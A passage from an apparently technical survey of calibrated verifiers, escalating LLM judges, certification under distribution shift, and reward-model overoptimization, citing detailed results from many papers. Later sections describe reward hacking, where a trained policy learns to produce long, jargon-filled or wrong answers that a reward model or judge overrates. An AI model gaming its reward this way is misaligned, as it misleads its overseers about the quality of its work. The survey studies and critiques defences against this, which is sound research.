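The figures on AIME are low partly because the problems are hard. The smallest model solved 0.4% of them, so estimating zero every time would have given a gap of about 0.004. When Park and colleagues gave every group of scores equal weight, including groups with few cases, the gap on AIME after correction was still between 0.13 and 0.40. Some of the larger scores were therefore still much too high.

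*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses conditional optimal transport instead. The method learns a function that uses the reward model's internal activations to turn its scores into a distribution of success probabilities. The function can only increase, so a higher quantile never has a lower value than a lower quantile, as it can when quantile regression estimates each one separately. Users can also request any quantile without retraining.

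On AIME, optimal transport reduced the mean squared error of the success estimates by 66% on average, and Ma and colleagues' own version of quantile regression reduced it by 47%. The comparison somewhat favours optimal transport, because they scored the mean of its distribution but the median from quantile regression, and the mean is better for minimizing squared error. Their uncorrected scores also had larger errors than Park and colleagues' scores, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

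Even after optimal transport, the average gap on AIME was between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six language models. The method also depends on how well the original reward model ranks solutions. When Ma and colleagues applied it to another reward model, ReasonEval-7B, the correction raised the mean squared error of the estimates for one language model on MATH500 from 0.14 to 0.22.

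## Judges that escalate, and a system that declines to promise

A certificate like Balaji's limits the error among the answers a verifier accepts, and the rest can go to a stronger judge. Xu and colleagues did this with their reward model's uncertain comparisons, but without any guarantee. Jung, Brahman and Choi's *Trust or Escalate* (2024) adds a guarantee. Its system compares pairs of answers, starting with a cheap LLM judge and moving to more expensive ones when the cheap judge's confidence is too low. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the system's verdicts meet it with a stated confidence, such as 90%. If even the strongest judge's confidence is too low, the system gives no verdict.

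### Simulated annotators

The acceptance rate of such a system depends on how well each judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the judge assigns to its own verdict. On AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following tasks, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, but its probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, had an AUROC of 0.457, so its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its correct verdicts.

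Jung and colleagues replaced this probability with a method called simulated annotators, which imitates asking several people. Suppose five people have each compared some pairs of answers. The judge reads a few of the first person's choices and predicts which answer that person would prefer in a new pair, then does the same for the other four. If it gives the first answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.7, so the judge picks the first answer with a confidence of 0.7.

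On AlpacaEval, this reduced GPT-4's average calibration error from 22 points to 9.5 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Mistral-7B's calibration error fell from 37 points to 7.5, and its AUROC rose to 0.632.

On AlpacaEval, most of GPT-4's improvement did not depend on what the annotators chose. When Jung and colleagues gave it examples with random choices, its calibration error was 11.3 points and its AUROC was 0.705, so most of the gain came from averaging over several prompts. The annotators' choices mattered more on a set of summaries of online posts, where random choices left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.734 and real ones raised it to 0.755.

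### Setting thresholds for a chain of judges

Jung and colleagues calibrate the judges one after another on comparisons that people have already decided. For the first judge, they choose a threshold by the same fixed-order testing that Balaji used. They then set aside the comparisons this judge would decide and calibrate the second judge on the rest. They calibrate the third judge on the comparisons that neither of the first two would decide.

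Each of three judges gets a third of the permitted failure probability, or about 3.3% if the total is 10%. The chain's selective error is a weighted average of the judges' selective errors, so it can exceed the limit only if at least one judge's error does. The probability of that is at most the sum of the three shares, which is 10%.

Splitting the failure probability among judges means each judge needs more labels. At a target of 85% agreement, a threshold can pass only if the judge would decide at least 21 calibration comparisons at that threshold and agree with people on all of them. With a single judge, 15 would be enough.

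The main test used about 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each of 1,000 random splits, the researchers calibrated on 500 comparisons and tested on the rest. The table shows the results for a target of 85%.

| Method | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
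|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 with the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Chain of three judges with tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with the voters about 78% of the time. The third method missed the target in almost half of the splits because it left no margin for chance variation. The chain met the target about as often as the guarantee required, and GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the chain's verdicts.

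Simulated annotators also multiply the number of calls to each judge. With five annotators, the chain cost 2.8 times as much in OpenAI fees as asking GPT-4 about every pair once. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4 baseline and still accepted 60.9% of pairs. The four extra annotators raised the acceptance rate by 2.3 points and more than quadrupled the cost.

Some of the pairs the system left undecided had no clear winner. Jung and colleagues asked three to five people about each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90% of them sided with the majority when the system had given a verdict, and 82% when it had abstained. A stronger judge may not help much with the more disputed pairs. The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, so if voters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer, a judge that shares this preference can meet the target.

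### Searching the web before abstaining

Two papers from August 2026 extend the approach. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) escalate to a web search instead of a stronger model. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, it judges the answer again using the top three search results. If its confidence is still too low, the system abstains. Each attempt has its own confidence threshold, and the researchers set both together on 1,000 labelled questions.

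The search greatly increased the acceptance rate. With an error limit of 20%, Qwen3-8B judging its own answers could decide 7% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark without a search and 82% with one. For answers by the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the rate rose from 22% to 47%. Much of the gain came from better verdicts rather than better selection. On PopQA, which asks about less well-known subjects, Qwen3-8B's verdicts on its own answers were right 44% of the time without a search and 88% with one, so with a search it could meet the 20% limit without abstaining. With a 5% limit, no judge in the study could decide more than 21% of the questions in any benchmark.

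The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the proof applies to two thresholds fixed in advance, while the system tries every combination on the calibration set and keeps the one that accepts the most answers. Badshah and colleagues also report a version that corrects for this search, but their main results use the uncorrected one. The selective error, averaged over 100 random splits, stayed within the limit in every setting, but often by only one or two points, and it varied by about as much from split to split. Some splits probably exceeded the limit, and the averages don't show whether 95% of splits stayed within it.

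### Choosing from more than two answers

Developers often need a judge to pick the best of ten or twenty drafts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that a judge's confidence becomes less informative as the number of drafts grows. They compared every pair of 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. When Qwen2.5-72B chose among five summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs. With twenty summaries, it happened in 34%. A random order would give about 50%.

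Their method therefore starts with a shortlist. On the calibration set, they check how highly the judge ranked the answer that people preferred. If that answer was in the judge's top three often enough, conformal prediction guarantees that a shortlist of three will contain the preferred answer at least 90% of the time. The judge then chooses from the shortlist, but only if its top answer leads the second by more than a threshold. They set this threshold by fixed-order testing, so that when the preferred answer is on the shortlist, the judge's choice is right at least 90% of the time. When the judge does choose, it therefore agrees with people at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred answer no more often in those cases than in general, which Li and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove.

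When Qwen2.5-72B chose among ten chatbot answers, the shortlist method accepted 58% of cases and met the 81% target in 95% of random splits. A comparable method without the shortlist accepted 44% and met the target in 67% of splits. On summaries, the shortlist method with three judges in sequence accepted 81% of cases, compared with 70% for the strongest of the three alone.

The paper attributes the simpler method's failures to the weaker link between confidence and agreement. This explanation is incomplete, because the guarantee of fixed-order testing doesn't depend on that link, so a weak link should only lower the acceptance rate. Chance differences between the calibration and test halves, of about 1,500 cases each, could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

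### What happens when the calibration data no longer match

All three guarantees assume that the calibration cases and later cases are exchangeable, and escalation does not relax this assumption. A shift can change which cases the first judge accepts and which it passes on. The second judge then receives a different mix of cases from the one used to set its threshold.

Jung and colleagues tested one kind of shift by dividing the chatbots in Chatbot Arena into two random groups, then calibrating on answers from one group and testing on the other. At the 85% target, the chain still succeeded in 91.0% of runs, and the results for other targets were similar. But the users and the kinds of questions stayed the same, and a random division does not systematically separate weak chatbots from strong ones. Calibrating on older chatbots and testing on newer ones would be a harder test.

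Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months. Fewer than half of the top results were the same, but the old thresholds still kept the average error within the limit, and the acceptance rate changed by at most six points. This test also kept the questions and answers fixed. The researchers say that a new task, a new judge or a new model writing the answers would require recalibration. Li and colleagues likewise recommend calibration data from the domain where the judge will work. None of these results contradicts Balaji's finding that certified thresholds usually failed on harder benchmarks.

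Even a shift that leaves the guarantee intact can increase the human workload. Jung and colleagues' chain accepted 55% of comparisons when the chatbots changed, compared with 63% in the main test. An operator with enough staff to review 40% of the comparisons could have handled the remaining 37% in the main test, but not the 45% left after the change.

### A minimum acceptance rate

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator set both a limit on the selective error and a minimum acceptance rate. The method either certifies that a threshold meets both requirements on the target traffic or refuses to certify any threshold. The minimum acceptance rate is needed because a verifier can meet the error limit by deciding almost nothing.

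The two requirements may be impossible to meet together. Suppose a judge is wrong in 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and the selective error limit is 5%. The judge's error rate is 3 points below the limit on easy cases and 25 points above it on hard ones, so it can accept 3/25 = 0.12 hard cases, chosen at random, for every easy one. If half the traffic is easy, the judge can accept at most 0.5 × 1.12 = 56% of all cases. If only a fifth is easy, the maximum is 0.2 × 1.12 = 22.4%.

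An operator could therefore promise to decide half of the traffic before such a shift but not after it, even though the judge's accuracy on each kind of case has not changed. To still decide half, the system would have to accept all the easy cases and enough hard ones to add another 30% of the traffic, which would give a selective error of 18.8%. More calibration data would not help. The operator would have to lower the promised rate, tolerate more errors or find a judge that is wrong in at most 7% of the hard cases it accepts.

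### Labels for the error, unlabelled cases for the rate

When a promise is possible, certifying it requires two kinds of data. Estimating the error requires correct verdicts, which come from labelled source cases weighted by the density ratio. Estimating the acceptance rate only requires counting the target cases that score above the threshold, so those cases don't need labels.

Both estimates must be more precise when the promised rate is close to the maximum. In the example before the shift, suppose the operator promises to decide 50% of the traffic and uses a threshold that accepts 53%. The selective error is then 3.6%, which is 1.4 points below the limit, and the acceptance rate is 3 points above the promised rate. With these margins, each test would have an even chance of passing at 95% confidence with roughly 1,200 source labels and 750 unlabelled target cases. If the operator instead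 promised 53% and used a threshold that accepts 54.5%, both margins would be about half as large, and the tests would need about 5,000 labels and 3,000 unlabelled cases for the same chance of passing.

Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Both requirements grow with the inverse square of the gap between the promised rate and the maximum, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the data needed. In their simulations, the number of labels grew at almost exactly this rate in one family of problems and somewhat more slowly in two others.

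### Why wholly unknown weights rule out a certificate

These calculations assume that the operator knows the density ratio or can estimate it. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, and that limit is 2 or more, then some promises can be kept but no valid method can reliably certify them, however much data it has.

In a simplified version of their argument, traffic consists of a billion pairs of narrow topics, and the error limit is 50%. In each pair, the judge is wrong 40% of the time on one topic and 60% on the other. The two topics are equally common in the source, but in the target one of them makes up three quarters of the pair's traffic. If the more common topic is always the one the judge handles better, the target error is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%, which is within the limit. If it is always the one the judge handles worse,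 the error is 55%.

Labelled source cases give evidence about which topic in a pair is harder, and unlabelled target cases give evidence about which is more common. To combine the two, a method needs a source case and a target case from the same pair. With 1,000 of each spread evenly over a billion pairs, the chance of any match is about 0.1%. The good and bad situations therefore produce almost the same data, so any method that often certifies in the good situation will often certify wrongly in the bad one. A much larger sample would contain matches, but the proof can then use more topics.

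This example is a covariate shift with full overlap, and no topic is more than 1.5 times as common as before. Real traffic is unlikely to be so contrived, but the proof shows that a certificate requires an assumption about how complicated the weights are.

The practical version assumes, like Shihab and Afrin's method, that the ratio is constant within a few groups chosen in advance. If this is false, the certificate can be wrong without any sign in the data. Liu and colleagues built a simulation in which the weights varied within groups and were correlated with the judge's errors. The practical version issued wrong certificates there, while a version with the true weights remained valid.

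### How rarely the practical version certifies

The main audit covered 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each. The table compares the two versions with three simpler methods that do not guarantee both requirements under shift. A method fails in a run if it issues a certificate that violates either requirement, and the permitted failure rate is 5%.

| Method | Settings with any certificates | Settings with significantly too many failures |
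|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 583 | 0 |
| Practical version, weights estimated | 8 | 0 |
| No test of the acceptance rate | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |

Neither version of the new method issued a wrong certificate. For the practical version, this is weak evidence by itself, because it hardly ever certified. A separate test therefore used favourable settings with large samples, where the practical version issued 16,297 certificates and none were wrong.

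The caution requires a lot of data. In one setting, the version with known weights certified in every run once it had 16,384 cases, while the practical version needed 1,048,576. The two versions differ in other details too, so estimating the weights may not explain the whole factor of 64. Finer groups make the assumption of constant weights more plausible, but they make a certificate harder to obtain. With about a million cases, the practical version certified in every run with four groups, in 72% of runs with eight, and never with sixteen or more.

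### A refusal on news questions

Liu and colleagues also tried the practical version on real data. The source was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the target was NewsQA, a set about news stories. A language model answered the questions, and the method had to accept answers to at least 60% of the target questions with a selective error of at most 10%. For both models tested, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method refused in all 1,000 resamplings of the data.

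The researchers then used the correct answers for NewsQA to estimate what share of the questions each model could have answered within the limit. With the 10% limit, Llama could have answered about 5% and DeepSeek about 21%. Even with a 20% limit, DeepSeek could have answered only about 53%, so the refusals were almost certainly right.

A simpler method that treats the estimates as exact would have misled an operator using Llama. It classified the promise as safe in 99.9% of resamplings, although the actual selective error was 27.8%, nearly three times the limit. With DeepSeek, it made the same mistake in only 0.1% of resamplings, so this much less cautious method would usually have ruled out the promise too.

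A refusal is useful when it stops the operator from making a promise that cannot be kept. But it is poor evidence that the promise is impossible, because the practical version refuses in most settings where the promise could be kept. In the audit, it issued no certificate in at least 575 settings where the version with known weights could certify.

The method reports which test failed, to help the operator decide what to do next. If no threshold clearly accepts enough cases, the operator can collect more unlabelled target data. If some thresholds do but none passes the error test, more source labels may help. On NewsQA the error test failed, so an operator following this guidance would have collected more SQuAD labels. The researchers estimated that no number of these would have been enough, but they could tell only because they had labels from the target.

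An operator may therefore learn more from even a few target labels than from a refusal. If people check 103 randomly chosen target answers above a threshold fixed in advance and find at most five errors, the binomial bound gives 95% confidence that the error rate above the threshold is at most 10%, without any weights. If they find 28 errors, about the number expected at Llama's error rate, the operator learns that the judge or the promised limit has to change.

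## A reward model that a policy is trained to please

When developers train a language model against a reward model, the training itself causes the distribution shift, whereas in the earlier cases tasks and traffic changed for reasons unrelated to the verifier. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, including answers that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The reward model's errors therefore become more frequent, even if its score for any particular answer never changes. The average score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stops improving and eventually falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

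### Overoptimization and ensembles

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They tracked how far the policy had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is than the original model to write a given answer, averaged over the policy's answers. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

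In 2023, Coste and colleagues tried to prevent the decline with ensembles of reward models. They trained policies on the ensemble's mean score, its lowest score, or its mean score minus a multiple of the variance. The two cautious rules, the second and third, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions that year, but found that an ensemble's members can make the same mistakes.

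Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects the three rules. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against a reward model.) The combined score is

−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is a member's score and β sets the degree of caution. A large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the formula gives 0.43 at β = 1, and the result approaches −1 as β shrinks. The variance rule is an approximation, the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. It gives 0.68 at β = 1 but −5.8 at β = 0.1, far below any member's score.

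Later results show that a better reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring. These models consistently beat direct-scoring models on validation data, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used them to train policies.

The decline can begin while the policy is still close to the original model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a proxy reward. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, while the answers grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon. In a smaller test on 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between two early checkpoints, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01.

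A rise followed by a fall is one of four possible paths. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the others as steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

### The exact weights for best-of-n selection

Selection can cause overoptimization without any training. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This is the only case where we know exactly how optimization changes the distribution of answers.

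Let u be an answer's score quantile, the share of the policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a quantile below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the selected answer's quantile. A single answer has density 1 everywhere, so the density ratio is

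w(u) = n · u^(n−1).

With n = 4, an answer at the median gets a weight of 0.5 and one at the top gets 4. With n = 32, the median answer's weight is almost zero and the top answer's is 32.

These weights determine how much a set of labelled single answers is worth after selection. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the labels, is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

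∫₀¹ n² u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n − 1).

The effective sample size is therefore a fraction (2n − 1)/n² of the number of labels, which is 7/16 or 44% at n = 4 and 63/1,024 or 6% at n = 32. It falls this far because selection mostly picks from a few high-scoring answers. The best of 32 answers is in the top 2% of scores with probability 1 − 0.98³², or 48%. Only about two of 100 calibration labels would be in that top 2%, and they would carry about half the total weight.

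The benefit of selection grows much more slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers answers whose true quality is normally distributed. Even a perfect selector then gains at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations on average. The actual average gain is about 1.0 at n = 4 and 2.1 at n = 32, so it roughly doubles while the value of the labels falls by a factor of seven.

Weighted conformal prediction with these weights is valid under four conditions:

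- The calibration answers are single random draws from the policy that writes the candidates.
- The calibration prompts come from the same distribution as the new ones.
- The system selects by score alone and breaks ties at random.
- The user knows each calibration answer's quantile among answers to its own prompt, which in practice means scoring many unlabelled answers per prompt.

The last condition is needed because a score of 0.7 might be near the top for a hard prompt and near the bottom for an easy one, so ranking answers to different prompts together would give the wrong weights. When all four conditions hold, selection is a covariate shift, because choosing an answer for its score does not change whether the answer is correct. Overlap holds too, since no weight exceeds n.

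Training against the reward model breaks the first condition. The new policy writes its own answers instead of picking from the old policy's, and it can produce kinds of answers that the calibration set doesn't contain. In principle, we can still calculate a density ratio from the probabilities that the two policies give to an answer. But if the new policy makes each of 500 words 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 40 billion. A few hundred calibration answers will contain nothing like that answer, so there is no label to apply the weight to. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the main practical obstacle to conformal methods under shift is that such ratios are hard to evaluate for high-dimensional data.

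### How far selection can amplify an error

The same weights limit how wrong the average reward can become. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive the limit for any shift with overlap. Let e be the reward model's score for an answer minus the true reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error after the shift equals the average of w · e over the reward model's training data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

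|average of w · e| ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of e²).

The first factor is an amplification factor, and the second is the root-mean-square error on the training data. For best-of-n selection from the policy that wrote the training answers, the amplification factor is n/√(2n − 1), or 1.5 at n = 4 and 4.0 at n = 32. It also equals 1/√f, where f is the effective sample size divided by the number of labels. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 could therefore overstate the average reward by up to 0.15 for the best of four answers and 0.40 for the best of 32.

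The error reaches this limit when it is proportional to the weight, so that the reward model most overrates the answers that selection favours most. For n = 32, it would overrate the very top answers by 0.79 and those below the median by almost nothing. Its average error would be 0.025 on single answers and 0.40 on selected answers. If the errors were unrelated to the scores, selection would leave the average error unchanged.

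Changes in the prompts multiply the factor. If hard prompts also rose from 20% to 60% of the total, as in the earlier LLM judge example, the factor for prompts would be √2 and the combined factor for the best of 32 would be up to 5.7.

For a trained policy, the bound soon becomes useless. The average of w² over the training data equals the average of w over the new policy's answers, which is at least e raised to the KL divergence. The amplification factor is the square root of this average, so at a KL divergence of 10 it is at least e⁵, or about 148. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bound then rules out nothing unless the root-mean-square error is below 0.007.

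Tang and colleagues also point out that users usually cannot observe this error in preference data. Testing the policy on more prompts reduces the sampling error in the average score but not the error due to the shift.

### Certified checkers under selection

A certificate for a reasoning checker can also fail under best-of-n selection. Suppose a fifth of problems are so hard that every solution is wrong, and the checker accepts 5% of those solutions. On the other problems, every solution is right and the checker accepts 60%. About 2% of accepted solutions are then wrong. If the system submits only the highest-scoring of 32 solutions, it has 32 chances on each hard problem to produce a wrong solution that the checker accepts. The checker then accepts the submitted solution on 81% of the hard problems and almost all of the others, so about 17% of accepted solutions are wrong.

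Balaji tested this on new GSM8K problems with two of the models from the certification study. Each certificate came from unselected traces on half the problems, 74 for one model and 122 for the other. On the remaining problems, the system submitted the highest-scoring of up to 32 traces. The target selective error was 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. The table shows the error among accepted traces as a multiple of the target, counting only runs that issued a certificate.

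| Model and signal | Certificates issued | One trace | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |

In three of the four cases, the error exceeded the target at n = 32. For the probe on Qwen3-4B, about 15% of accepted traces were wrong, above the 10% target. But in every case, at most 5.6% of all runs exceeded the target, below the permitted 10%, because most runs produced no certificate.

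Submitting the trace that the probe scored highest made Qwen3.5-4B more accurate, by either 3.8 or 7.7 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). With the same selection method, Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was about 3 points lower at n = 32. The probe ranked Qwen3.5-4B's traces better, with an AUROC of 0.82 on the original problems compared with 0.71 for Qwen3-4B. That may explain the difference, but two models are too few to tell.

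Balaji restored the guarantee by applying the same selection to the calibration traces. This requires generating 32 traces for every calibration problem, but only the selected one needs a label. Each of these labels counts in full, whereas reweighting the 74 old labels would have made them only as informative as about five. The average acceptance rate still fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it rose from 9% to 22% because selection had reduced that model's error to 12%, below its target.

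### Intervals that discount uncertain rewards

During training, developers can't reselect old answers to imitate the new policy. Two methods from 2026 instead put an interval around every reward and reduce how much the policy learns from uncertain rewards. Both modify GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely.

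*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A helpful answer scores 8, while a long one full of buzzwords scores 20. The four scores average 9, so the helpful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66.

Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to estimate several quantiles of the reward. It uses the median as the score and a conformal interval, calibrated on held-out labels, to measure uncertainty. It treats the interval's width as noise, subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores, and calls the remainder the signal variance S. If Nᵢ is the noise variance of answer i, the new advantage is

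S/(S + Nᵢ) × (score − average)/√S.

If the long answer's interval is 16.5 points wide and the others' are 3.3 points wide, UARM's formula gives noise variances of about 100 and 4. The scores have a variance of 44, so S is 44 − 28 = 16. The long answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.38, but the helpful answer's also falls, from −0.15 to −0.20. UARM leaves the group's average unchanged, so it can shrink a misleading advantage but cannot reverse its sign.

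UARM's conversion from interval width to noise also looks too cautious. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, which for a normal distribution gives twice the standard deviation and so overstates the noise variance fourfold. If the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the scores, S becomes almost zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the group.

UARM's intervals identified reliable scores in existing preference data. In HelpSteer, the reward model explained 54% of the variance in helpfulness ratings on the half of the test cases with the least uncertainty, compared with 36% on a random half. The best competing methods reached 53%. Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report no results from training a policy. They also calibrate once, on data from the training distribution, and acknowledge that severe shift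 during policy training may make the intervals unreliable.

One response is to recalibrate during training. *C-GRPO* (2026) does this at each checkpoint, using the current policy's answers to problems with known solutions. In its theory, coverage can fall between calibration and use by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. For best-of-n selection, this distance is 0.47 at n = 4 and 0.87 at n = 32, so a 90% guarantee would shrink to 43% and 3%, though actual coverage can be much higher. *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026), which studies automated searches for neural network designs, notes that periodic recalibration always lags behind the search and guarantees nothing between recalibrations.

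### Range-GRPO

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, adjust the intervals at every update without new labels. Their main experiment uses labelled mathematics problems and unlabelled questions on other subjects, so it combines a change of subject with a changing policy. It works as follows:

1. After a warm-up on the labelled problems, an LLM judge grades the policy's answers on five criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Three criteria concern the answer itself, such as whether the judge can verify it. The other two measure how many of the policy's other answers to the same prompt agree with it.
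2. A small model learns to predict from the five grades whether an answer is correct. Its errors on separate labelled answers form the calibration set.
3. At each update on unlabelled prompts, a classifier compares the grades of fresh answers with those of the labelled ones. This gives the density ratios for weighted conformal prediction, which puts a nominal 90% interval around each predicted reward.

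Grades are much easier to compare than texts, because only 3⁵ = 243 combinations are possible.

Range-GRPO then compares answers in pairs. If cᵢ is the midpoint of answer i's interval, hᵢ is half its width and G is the number of answers, the advantage is

(1/G) × sum over the other answers j of λ(cᵢ − cⱼ)/(hᵢ + hⱼ + λ).

Comparisons that involve a wide interval count for less, and λ sets how much less. If λ = 1 and the scores are the interval midpoints, the helpful answer in the earlier example would get an advantage of +0.19 instead of a negative one, because its unfavourable comparison with the long answer counts for little. The long answer would still get the largest advantage in the group, +1.01.

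In a training example from Lee and colleagues, the pairwise rule changed a correct answer's advantage from −0.0018 to +0.0027. The new sign is right, but both values are tiny compared with the other correct answers' advantages, which were above 0.1 when calculated from the midpoints. Without the correct verdict, the method also can't ensure that a reversal goes the right way.

The only measurement of coverage comes from a toy task in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had to choose one of ten words according to a hidden rule. The intervals contained the true reward in 93% of cases during training. This is encouraging, but the policy could not invent new kinds of answers. Range-GRPO reached 39.4% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for the best method that used a single point from each interval and 20.4% for UARM. Its lead over the single-point method may be due to chance, because each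 method had only three runs and the standard deviations were 7.7 points for Range-GRPO and 14.1 for the single-point method.

In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 labelled mathematics problems and 1,024 unlabelled questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives average accuracy. TraPO, the strongest competing method, selects unlabelled questions for training by comparing the policy's progress on them with its progress on labelled ones.

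| Method | Mathematics benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers for all 2,048 prompts | 41.9% | 57.8% |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7% | 56.6% |
| TraPO | 40.6% | 52.9% |
| UARM | 39.1% | 50.0% |

Range-GRPO nearly matched training with all the labels and generated 18% fewer responses than TraPO, even counting the judge's responses. But each figure comes from one training run, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the intervals. UARM got its scores from a separate reward model instead of the judge, and its learning rate was a third of Range-GRPO's. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the judge's grades without a version of Range-GRPO that uses the same judge but ignores the interval widths.

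The coverage guarantee assumes that the probability of an answer being correct, given its five grades, stays the same throughout training. Reward hacking would violate this assumption. Suppose 95% of answers with top grades are correct at the start, and the policy then learns to write wrong answers that the judge marks as verified. The share of top-graded answers that are correct might fall to 80%. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the probability of being correct has changed among answers with the same grades. The two agreement criteria increase the risk, since a policy that repeats the same wrong answer gets higher grades for agreement. The method also caps the largest 5% of weights for numerical stability, which biases the weights when the policy's answers become very different from the labelled ones.

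### When caution before training seems to backfire

Another precaution is to keep the policy close to a trusted model before training it against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made later reward hacking worse. They first trained Qwen3-14B on human preferences with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model and has a parameter, β, that penalizes departures from the original model. They then trained each resulting policy on GSM8K problems against an ensemble of three small reward models and compared the ensemble's scores with the share of correct answers.

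| β in the first stage | Cumulative hacking measure | Disagreement in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

By this measure, hacking increased with caution. However, three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the order alone cannot support the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level. Sahoo and colleagues also derive an optimal β of 1.08 by fitting a three-parameter curve to these three points, but such a curve would fit any three such points almost perfectly.

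The hacking measure is doubtful too. It divides the ensemble's score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up only the positive differences. The difference was mostly negative, so by this measure accuracy usually improved more than the score did, though the paper interprets the negative values the opposite way. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because the first test batch contained no correct answers. The measure would then divide later accuracy by a constant of about 0.00000012, added to avoid division by zero, so an accuracy of 36% would give a ratio of 3 million. If so, the three totals are not on a common scale.

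The experiment also changed two things at once, because the second stage had its own penalty for departing from the first-stage policy, and that penalty increased with β as well. We would expect a stronger penalty to reduce hacking, so it does not obviously explain the result, but we cannot attribute the result to the first stage alone.

The measurements provide little support for the proposed mechanism. According to the paper, a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and makes the reward models disagree. But the variety of the answers, measured by entropy, was almost the same for all three policies, and the most cautious policy's answers were closest to the training data. Only the increase in disagreement fits the explanation. In the paper's own proof, entropy does not fall as β rises, which also contradicts its claim about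 entropy.

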